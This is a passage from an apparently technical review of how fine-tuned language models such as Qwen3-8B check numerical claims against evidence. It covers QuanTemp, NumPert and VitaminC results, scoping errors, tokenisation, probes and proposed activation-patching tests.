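They offer a different argument, based on how far each new number is from the original. Qwen3-8B gained the most percentage points on small changes. They argue that a model that had only learned to recognise edited claims should instead improve equally at every distance, or most where the edit is most obvious. The last column below adds the share of the untuned model's errors that disappeared.

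| Distance from the original number | Accuracy after training | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.07% | 5.90 | 60% |
| Up to 10% | 95.49% | 7.50 | 62% |
| Over 10%, up to 25% | 98.55% | 8.44 | 85% |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | 99.39% | 5.26 | 90% |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 98.83% | 4.77 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 99.60% | 2.91 | 88% |

The last column weakens the argument. The untuned model already judged 96.69% of the claims with the largest changes correctly, so training could add at most 3.31 points there. Measured by errors removed, training helped least when the number had changed by no more than 10% or not at all. The groups also mix different kinds of edit and consist mostly of claims that were already false.

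The combined score of 87.5 on number words is better evidence. If the edits followed the 10% recipe, the trained model usually distinguished two versions of a claim whose numbers differed by only a tenth. Clues in the wording could explain some of that result.

### Spanish claims and AVeriTeC

Aarnes and Setty then tested the 8-billion-parameter model on two collections it had not trained on. For the test on Spanish claims, it had been fine-tuned only in English. The fine-tuned model caught 97.07% of the 717 claims whose label had changed from true to false, while the untuned model caught 73.71% of those for which it gave a readable answer. The fine-tuned model caught all 70 minus-sign edits and at least 96% of every other kind of edit.

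The model was no better at recognising Spanish claims that stayed true, accepting 79.55% of them compared with 79.04% before. It accepted 91.38% of such claims in English. Only 64.4% of its "true" verdicts in Spanish were right, up from 42.4%. Macro-F1 rose by 8.43 points (95% interval 6.26 to 10.72) to 85.31.

This is good evidence that the training carries over to another language. It is less clear whether it carries over to other kinds of evidence, because the Spanish evidence also consists of long fact-checking articles, with a median of 584 words. Any habit of relying on the journalist's opinion would carry over to these articles along with the ability to compare numbers.

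The evidence in AVeriTeC instead comes as questions and answers, which Aarnes and Setty had Claude Opus 4.7 turn into passages averaging 114 words. They used 119 numerical claims and 631 edited versions. Fine-tuning did not improve accuracy on readable answers here. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as the untuned one on edits that changed the value, and lower on edits that kept it (90.12% compared with 95.65%). The overall difference could be due to chance.

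The gain on AVeriTeC was that the trained model always returned a readable verdict. Putting two examples in the prompt might achieve much the same without fine-tuning. Doing so had already removed most of the unreadable answers in English, but Aarnes and Setty did not try that prompt on AVeriTeC.

### Limits of the training results

Aarnes and Setty report a single run of each configuration, because repeating more than 20 of them would have been too expensive. The largest contrasts are unlikely to be due to chance. With uncompressed weights, the model trained only on originals caught 9.42% of label-changing edits, and the one trained without "about" accepted 55.40% of correct roundings. Smaller differences are less certain, such as the gap between 97.67% and 98.74% on label-changing edits, which amounts to 11 claims.

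All the trained models belong to the Qwen3 family. Aarnes and Setty expect similar results from other model families, since untuned Llama models make the same kinds of mistakes, but they have not tested this. The edits cover simple quantities in digits or words, so the results may not extend to unit conversions, calculations with dates, or figures in tables. When the numbers were edited in the evidence instead of the claim, the model trained on edited claims did worse than the untuned one.

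The models also received evidence that a fact-checker had already gathered and explained. A new claim has no existing fact-check, so a program has to search for sources, which may be incomplete or contradictory. Aarnes and Setty do not settle whether the gains would hold with such sources.

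## Comparing quantities or matching wording

After training on edited claims, Qwen3-8B (no later than October 2026) caught nearly 98% of the edits that made a true claim false. It could have done this by comparing quantities or by other methods, each of which should fail on different claims.

### What each explanation predicts

Two other explanations fit many of the errors usually attributed to matching wording. A model may base its verdict on the tone of the fact-checking article. Or it may compare quantities but use the wrong figure from the evidence, such as one for a different year, group or unit.

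The table gives the verdicts each explanation predicts for a claim that was true before the edit. In the last column, the claim stays the same and a number in the evidence changes.

| What the model does | Small change to the number | Large change to the number | Same value in new notation | Changed number in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares quantities | "false" if the wording doesn't allow the difference | "false" | "true" | changes if the new number contradicts the claim |
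| Matches wording | "true" | "true" | "true", perhaps slightly less often | stays "true" |
| Reads the article's tone | "true" | "true" | "true" | stays "true" if the tone is the same |
| Uses the wrong figure | depends on which figure it uses | usually "false", unless the new number matches another figure | same as before the edit | may stay "true" if it is looking at another figure |

A model that only matched exact digits would reject small and large changes alike, and would also reject "twelve thousand" when the evidence has "12,000".

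No single row fits every model. GPT-5 (August 2025) got both number-word versions right for at least 63% of the claims, which a model couldn't do by matching wording, matching digits or reading tone alone. The version of Qwen3-8B trained only on original claims fits the tone row best, because it mostly ignored the number but still rejected nearly all the false claims.

Reading the article's stance can help a model judge a claim. For example, a model needs the journalist's explanation to see why the claim about the Republican tax plan is false. But the stance becomes misleading when someone edits the claim.

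Replacing the fact-checking article with its primary source could show whether a model compares quantities or relies on the article's tone. For the unemployment claim, the source would be the Bureau of Labor Statistics release, which gives the rate without commenting on anyone's claim. A model that relied on tone should then do much worse on both the original and edited claims.

### Figures attached to the wrong year, group or unit

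In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, Smink (2026) studied models that use the wrong figure or misread what a figure refers to. A scoping error occurs when a model ties a quantity to the wrong subject, period, unit, population, condition or source. For example, one claim was that an estimated 50 percent of households would see their water bills fall. The model confused the share of households with the size of the reduction and wrote that no data supported a 50 percent decrease in bills.

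The model misread that number in the claim. Models can also combine figures that don't belong together. When checking a claim that police had killed nearly 1,000 people between April 2020 and April 2021, the model estimated about 1,168 deaths for 2021, added the 1,021 for 2020 and got 2,189 for a single year. In other cases, the model recalls a figure from memory and treats it as part of the evidence.

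A human annotator checked the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (no later than June 2026) on 38 QuanTemp claims, once with retrieved evidence and once with gold evidence. The claims were unedited, and some were labelled Conflicting.

| Evidence | Answers with a scoping error | Among right verdicts | Among wrong verdicts | Errors that contributed to a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
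| Retrieved | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 8 of 19 | 9 of 19 | 6 |
| Gold | 14 of 38 (36.8%) | 8 of 23 | 6 of 15 | 4 |

Scoping errors were common even when the model had the right evidence. The rate was 36.8%, although with so few claims the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 53%. When the model was given retrieved evidence, the annotator found arithmetic errors in only two answers. This small model evidently had more trouble identifying what numbers referred to than calculating with them.

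But scoping errors were almost as common in answers with right verdicts as in those with wrong ones. With gold evidence, they contributed to only 4 of the 15 wrong verdicts, so most must have had other causes.

Smink also built an automatic checker around Qwen2.5-14B. It lists the numbers in a model's reasoning, checks how the model used each one, and gives more weight to those that matter most to the verdict. On the full test set with gold evidence, it flagged 33.3% of answers with correct verdicts and 35.6% of those with incorrect verdicts. The checker agreed only moderately with the annotator, so these percentages are rough.

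A simpler checker, which had access to the correct verdicts, reported scoping errors in 48.8% of the answers with wrong verdicts but only 1.2% of those with right ones. The annotator had found many in both groups, so access to the correct verdicts seems to have led this checker to report errors mainly where the verdict was wrong. People who read a model's reasoning only after the model has made a mistake could be misled in the same way.

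The edits in NumPert and the 2026 study are a poor test for scoping errors. A random replacement such as 423,823 will seldom match another figure in the article, so a model can reject it without working out what each figure refers to. A harder edit would use a figure that the article gives for something else, such as replacing February's rate in the unemployment claim with the rate for another month mentioned in the evidence. A model that checks only whether a number appears in the article would accept the edited claim.

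### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

With VitaminC, a dataset that Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay published in 2021, researchers can test models without editing claims. It pairs each claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after a factual revision. Suppose the claim is that a film grossed more than $25 million, and an editor changes the article's figure from $24.9 million to $26 million. The revision turns a sentence that contradicts the claim into one that supports it.

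For their 2026 study, Aarnes and Setty kept only claims that contain a quantity and real revisions that changed a number, leaving out revisions that annotators had invented. They also left out cases where the evidence couldn't settle the claim. This gave them 11,887 test cases, including 5,227 contrastive pairs, in which the same claim appears with two versions of the evidence that support opposite verdicts.

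These pairs rule out several shortcuts. A model can't get both verdicts right from the claim alone, because the same claim is true in one half of the pair and false in the other. The evidence in each half is a single sentence, with a median length of 26 words, so it contains no journalist's argument and few competing figures. The two evidence sentences in a pair are often nearly identical, so a model that matches wording should usually give both the same verdict.

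Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model gets both verdicts right. For $P$ pairs it is

$$\text{pair accuracy}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\mathbf{1}\big[v(c_j,e_j^{+})=\text{true and }v(c_j,e_j^{-})=\text{false}\big],$$

where $c_j$ is the claim, $e_j^{+}$ is the sentence that supports it, $e_j^{-}$ is the sentence that contradicts it and $v$ is the model's verdict. A model that always gives both halves the same verdict scores 0%, although it gets half of the individual verdicts right. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give about 25%.

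All the models in the next table are versions of Qwen3-8B from October 2026 or earlier. The last two columns give the share of pairs in which the model rejected the claim when given the supporting sentence or accepted it when given the contradicting one. Unreadable answers count as errors.

| Training | Prompt | Accuracy on single cases | Pair accuracy | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
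| None | instructions only | 90.96% | 84.25% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| QuanTemp with edited claims | instructions only | 78.35% | 54.45% | 15.0% | 31.5% |
| QuanTemp with edited claims | compare step by step | 74.98% | 46.15% | 10.7% | 44.2% |
| QuanTemp with edited claims | examples of mismatched numbers | 76.18% | 53.74% | 24.2% | 23.2% |
| QuanTemp with edited claims | explanation of limits | 85.16% | 69.16% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
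| VitaminC | instructions only | 98.05% | 96.56% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| QuanTemp and VitaminC | instructions only | 98.25% | 97.15% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The untuned model did better than its pair accuracy suggests. About two-thirds of its errors were unreadable answers (704 in all), and it was right in 96.68% of the cases where its answer was readable. To do this, it almost certainly had to compare quantities. The same model caught only 69.59% of changed number words in QuanTemp, where a typical article is about 20 times as long. Finding the relevant figure in a long article may therefore be harder than comparing two figures, though the two tests also differ in notation and in the size of the changes.

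Training on edited claims lowered pair accuracy by almost 30 points. The trained model gave the same verdict to both halves of about 45% of the pairs. It usually erred by accepting both.

### Checking closeness instead of the stated limit

Aarnes and Setty looked through more than 1,400 pairs that only the trained model got wrong. From a consistent pattern in these errors, they conclude that the model checks whether two numbers are approximately equal and ignores the inequality in the claim. In one pair, it accepted $24.9 million as support for a claim that something had grossed "more than $25 million".

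This explanation is compatible with the model's high scores on QuanTemp. A closeness rule accepts a claim when

$$\frac{|x-r|}{r}\le\tau,$$

where $x$ is the figure in the evidence, $r$ is the figure in the claim and $\tau$ is the largest relative difference that the model tolerates. The claim about $25 million requires $x>r$ instead. Here $x$ is 24.9 and $r$ is 25, a difference of only 0.4%. The model also rejected 96.30% of changed number words in QuanTemp, most of which should be about 10% off if the edits followed NumPert's recipe. A tolerance between 0.4% and 10% would explain both results.

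The training data may have taught the model to treat a number far from the evidence as wrong, whatever the inequality. The edits that make a claim false move its number away from the evidence, so a model can usually judge these claims correctly by measuring that distance. The labels also sometimes count a model as correct when it ignores words such as "over", as with "over 10–15 million filed".

Judging claims by how close the numbers are would also explain some of the wrongly rejected claims. If a film grossed $60 million, the claim that it grossed more than $25 million is true, but the two numbers are far apart. Aarnes and Setty do not say how often this happened, or how many of the model's errors involved a limit. Sorting the errors by the distance between the numbers and by words such as "more than" would show how much closeness explains. A model that matched wording would also accept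 the $24.9 million sentence, but it would accept contradicting sentences with very different figures as well.

Part of the model's deficit could come from the shorter evidence. It was trained on articles of several hundred words, while VitaminC provides one sentence. Aarnes and Setty call the deficit a conservative estimate for this reason, but if short evidence puts the model at a disadvantage, the test makes it look worse at comparing numbers than it is.

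The untuned model also had an advantage, because it wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning for each case, while the trained models gave only a verdict. But the version trained on VitaminC got 96.56% of the pairs right with only a verdict, so a model can do this task without writing out its reasoning. An error in the testing program is also unlikely. When Aarnes and Setty used the same program to repeat the QuanTemp test, the results differed from the published ones by only three cases out of 6,175.

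### Trying to repair the rule with prompts

Aarnes and Setty tried three prompts on the model trained on edited claims. In one, they asked it to extract the quantities, put them in the same form and compare them step by step. With this prompt, pair accuracy fell to 46.15%, and the model wrongly accepted even more claims. Under all three prompts it wrote only a verdict of about 15 characters, without any steps, apparently because training had fixed the form of its answers.

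The prompt with false examples of mismatched numbers left pair accuracy almost unchanged at 53.74%. The model wrongly accepted fewer claims but wrongly rejected more, so it mostly became more likely to answer "false". The same kind of prompt had a similar effect on most models tested with it on QuanTemp.

In the third prompt, Aarnes and Setty explained that a claim with a limit is true only if the evidence satisfies the limit, and that being close is not enough. They illustrated this with invented figures and chose the prompt using separate VitaminC data. Pair accuracy rose to 69.16%, which recovered about half of the loss but was still 15 points below the untuned model. The gain is some evidence for the closeness explanation, since a general instruction to compare numbers did not help.

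### Training on changed evidence

To train the VitaminC version of Qwen3-8B, Aarnes and Setty drew 16,000 cases from 4,044 revisions, with almost equal numbers of true and false labels. Their program normally deletes repeated claims, which would have removed one half of every pair, so they changed it to keep both. The model was meant to learn from the contrast between the two halves.

After this training, the model got 96.56% of the test pairs right. It wrongly accepted a contradicting sentence in 2.5% of the pairs, compared with 31.5% for the model trained on edited claims. The test used different Wikipedia pages from the training data, so the model can't have memorised the articles.

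But the VitaminC model did poorly on QuanTemp, where its accuracy across original and edited claims was 80.86%, compared with 97.52% for the model trained on those edits. The next table breaks the scores down by type of claim, but combines claims that were originally true with the larger number that were already false.

| Training | Original claims | Value kept | Value changed | Hidden digits | Random number |
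|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp with edited claims | 96.13% | 94.95% | 98.80% | 100.00% | 99.86% |
| VitaminC | 79.29% | 72.69% | 92.26% | 57.88% | 95.12% |
| Both | 96.36% | 96.45% | 99.45% | 100.00% | 99.72% |

The VitaminC model handled random numbers well. Its low score on hidden digits is partly due to the convention of labelling those claims False, but the convention can't explain all of it. The score corresponds to 302 "true" verdicts on 717 claims, and only 216 of the claims were true before the edit, so the model accepted at least 86 claims that were already false.

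One possible reason is that VitaminC evidence states facts, whereas a fact-checking article often repeats a false claim before explaining what is wrong with it. A model trained on single factual sentences might treat the repeated claim as support. The long articles could also have caused errors in other ways. Either way, comparing numbers well in a short sentence is not enough to judge claims against fact-checking articles.

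The model trained on both collections did best, getting 97.15% of the VitaminC pairs right and 98.20% accuracy on QuanTemp. It beat the specialised VitaminC model by 0.59 percentage points of pair accuracy on VitaminC, and the specialised QuanTemp model by 0.68 percentage points of accuracy on QuanTemp. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference, but the combined training set was about twice as large as either of the others, which could explain some of the gain.

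Aarnes and Setty conclude that handling changed claims and handling changed evidence are distinct skills that one model can learn together. However, the untuned model did well on VitaminC without special training, which complicates this conclusion. Training on edited claims seems to have replaced a fairly good way of comparing numbers with a narrower one. The model trained on both may have learned to compare quantities in general, or a separate rule for each kind of evidence. Testing it on unit conversions or tables, which neither training set was designed to cover, could help show which it learned.

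### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

In NumPert, Aarnes and Setty found that two models wrote more reasoning when their verdicts were wrong. Qwen3-32B (no later than November 2025) averaged about 876 tokens when wrong and 397 when right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) averaged 877 and 635. They attribute this to overthinking, in which a model reasons at unnecessary length and loses track of simple evidence.

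Difficult claims could explain both the extra length and the errors, and the prompt lengths support this. The table gives the average number of tokens for Qwen3-32B without worked examples.

| Edit | Reasoning, wrong answers | Reasoning, right answers | Prompt, wrong answers | Prompt, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding with "about" | 1,265 | 371 | 2,159 | 1,304 |
| Minus sign | 847 | 339 | 1,215 | 1,073 |
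| Number in words | 796 | 378 | 1,648 | 1,240 |
| Random number | 713 | 364 | 1,576 | 1,324 |
| Range | 698 | 401 | 1,963 | 1,315 |
| Hidden digits | 717 | 428 | 1,235 | 1,018 |

For every edit, prompts that led to wrong answers were 13% to 66% longer than those that led to correct ones. Long reasoning can't have caused this difference, because the prompt contains only the instructions, claim and evidence, and its length is fixed before the model writes anything. Longer articles probably contain more figures, which would give the model more to write about and more chances to choose the wrong one.

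The verdict could also affect how many tokens a model uses. A model can reject a claim after finding one mismatch, but it may check every part before accepting one. When an edit makes a true claim false, every wrong answer is an acceptance, so some of the extra tokens could come from accepting claims in general. Aarnes and Setty do not report lengths separately for "true" and "false" verdicts.

A few very long answers can also distort the averages. Qwen3-32B made 17 errors on true claims with wrong roundings, including the Medicaid claim, on which it wrote nearly 7,000 tokens. If the average of 1,265 tokens covers only those 17 answers, leaving out the Medicaid answer would lower it to about 900. That is still more than twice the average for right answers, so this one case doesn't explain the whole difference.

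A better test would give a model the same claim many times with some randomness and compare the lengths of its right and wrong answers. Researchers could also limit how many tokens it writes. In the existing comparison, switching reasoning on helped two of the three models catch changed number words, so the comparison does not suggest that reasoning is harmful in general. Very long reasoning could still be a useful warning sign, whatever the cause, and a newsroom might have a person check the claims that lead to it.

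### How models represent numbers

A language model receives a number as pieces of text, not as a quantity. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these pieces, called tokens, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The tokeniser for Google's Gemma models splits a number into single digits, according to *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). Other tokenisers keep several digits together.

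The way a tokeniser splits a number can hide its size. If it takes three digits at a time from the left, 12000 becomes "120" and "00", while 120000 becomes "120" and "000". Both numbers start with the same token although one is ten times the other. Splitting from the right gives "12" and "000" for the smaller number and "120" and "000" for the larger one, so the splits line up with the thousands. The words "twelve thousand" produce different tokens, and the model has to learn that they mean the same quantity as 12000.

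Heil and Pramov (2025), in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, tested whether splitting numbers into tokens from right to left helps with fact-checking. Earlier research had found that this kind of splitting helps language models with arithmetic. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a model that processes text but does not generate it, to classify QuanTemp claims as True, False or Conflicting using evidence they had retrieved themselves. The table gives macro-F1 on the validation data, on a scale from 0 to 1.

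| Length of input | Usual tokens | Numbers cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Up to 1,024 tokens | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Splitting numbers into tokens from right to left made the results worse. F1 on True claims fell most, from 0.37 to 0.16 with short inputs. Heil and Pramov suggest that skill with numbers may matter less for this task than for arithmetic, and that their retrieved evidence was poor. Splitting numbers differently can't help if the evidence doesn't contain the relevant figure.

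The training may be another reason, because ModernBERT had learned from text with the usual tokens and was given the new ones only during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also stopped after two rounds with the new tokens, compared with five or six with the usual ones, and the model did worse even on its training data. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how a model trained with right-to-left tokens from the beginning would perform. It also didn't include edited claims, so it can't show whether tokenisation affects a model's ability to detect a changed number.

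Researchers can also look for numbers inside a model with a probe, a small program trained to recover a piece of information from the model's internal states. Early probes recovered only rough values. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) argues that this imprecision came from the probes and that the models store numbers much more precisely than those results suggested.

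Later probes look for a wave-like pattern. They assume that a model represents a number $n$ partly as points on circles,

$$n\mapsto\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is how far one must count to go once around the circle. If $T$ is 10, then 23 and 33 fall on the same point because they have the same last digit. A circle with $T=100$ separates them. Several circles together can identify a number much as the hands of a clock identify a time.

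*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes of this kind recovered numbers in ordinary sentences from six models in three families. This test is closer to fact-checking than earlier ones, which mostly used isolated numbers or sums. The result suggests that models usually have the information they need to tell 12,000 from 13,200, though the sentences were not claims paired with evidence.

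How a model represents numbers depends on its training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) used a probe to test for a circle of last digits in the embeddings of models trained to add. The probe identified the last digit 84% of the time in a model trained on nine-digit sums, but only 11% of the time in one trained on three-digit sums, compared with 10% for guessing. Fine-tuning on edited claims might also change how a model represents numbers, but nobody has checked.

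A model can also represent the right answer and still give a wrong one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used three-digit arithmetic questions and found that probes of a model's internal states could often recover both the correct digit and the digit the model went on to write. Other probes could detect whether the model's answer was wrong. Similarly, a model checking a claim might represent that two figures differ and still answer "true".

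### What nobody has measured inside the models

Finding a number with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it to reach a verdict. A fact-checking model could store both 12,000 and 13,200 precisely and then base its verdict on the article's tone. No published study appears to have traced how errors on edited claims arise inside a model. Aarnes and Setty write that they don't know why fine-tuning works. The model may give more weight to number tokens, learn to represent "3.5%" and "three point five percent" in the same way, or rely on some other signal.

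Activation patching has been proposed as one way to test whether a model compares quantities or matches wording. A researcher runs the model on two nearly identical inputs and saves its internal states. They then copy the states for one part of the first input into the run on the second and see whether the model's verdict changes. VitaminC's contrastive pairs suit this method because the claim stays the same and the correct verdict depends on a number in the evidence.

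Copying the states for the number should change the verdict if the model compares quantities, and have little effect if it matches the rest of the wording. For a QuanTemp article, the researcher could also copy the states for a passage in which the journalist criticises the claim. This should affect the verdict most if the model relies on tone. If changing the figure for another year or group altered the verdict, that would suggest a scoping error. The model trained on edited claims and the one trained on both collections would be good models to test, because they started from the same model and differ so much on limits such as "more than $25 million".

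Patching requires access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers can do it with Qwen3 but not with GPT-5.4 Pro or Gemini. Even a clear result for an 8-billion-parameter model might not apply to much larger ones.
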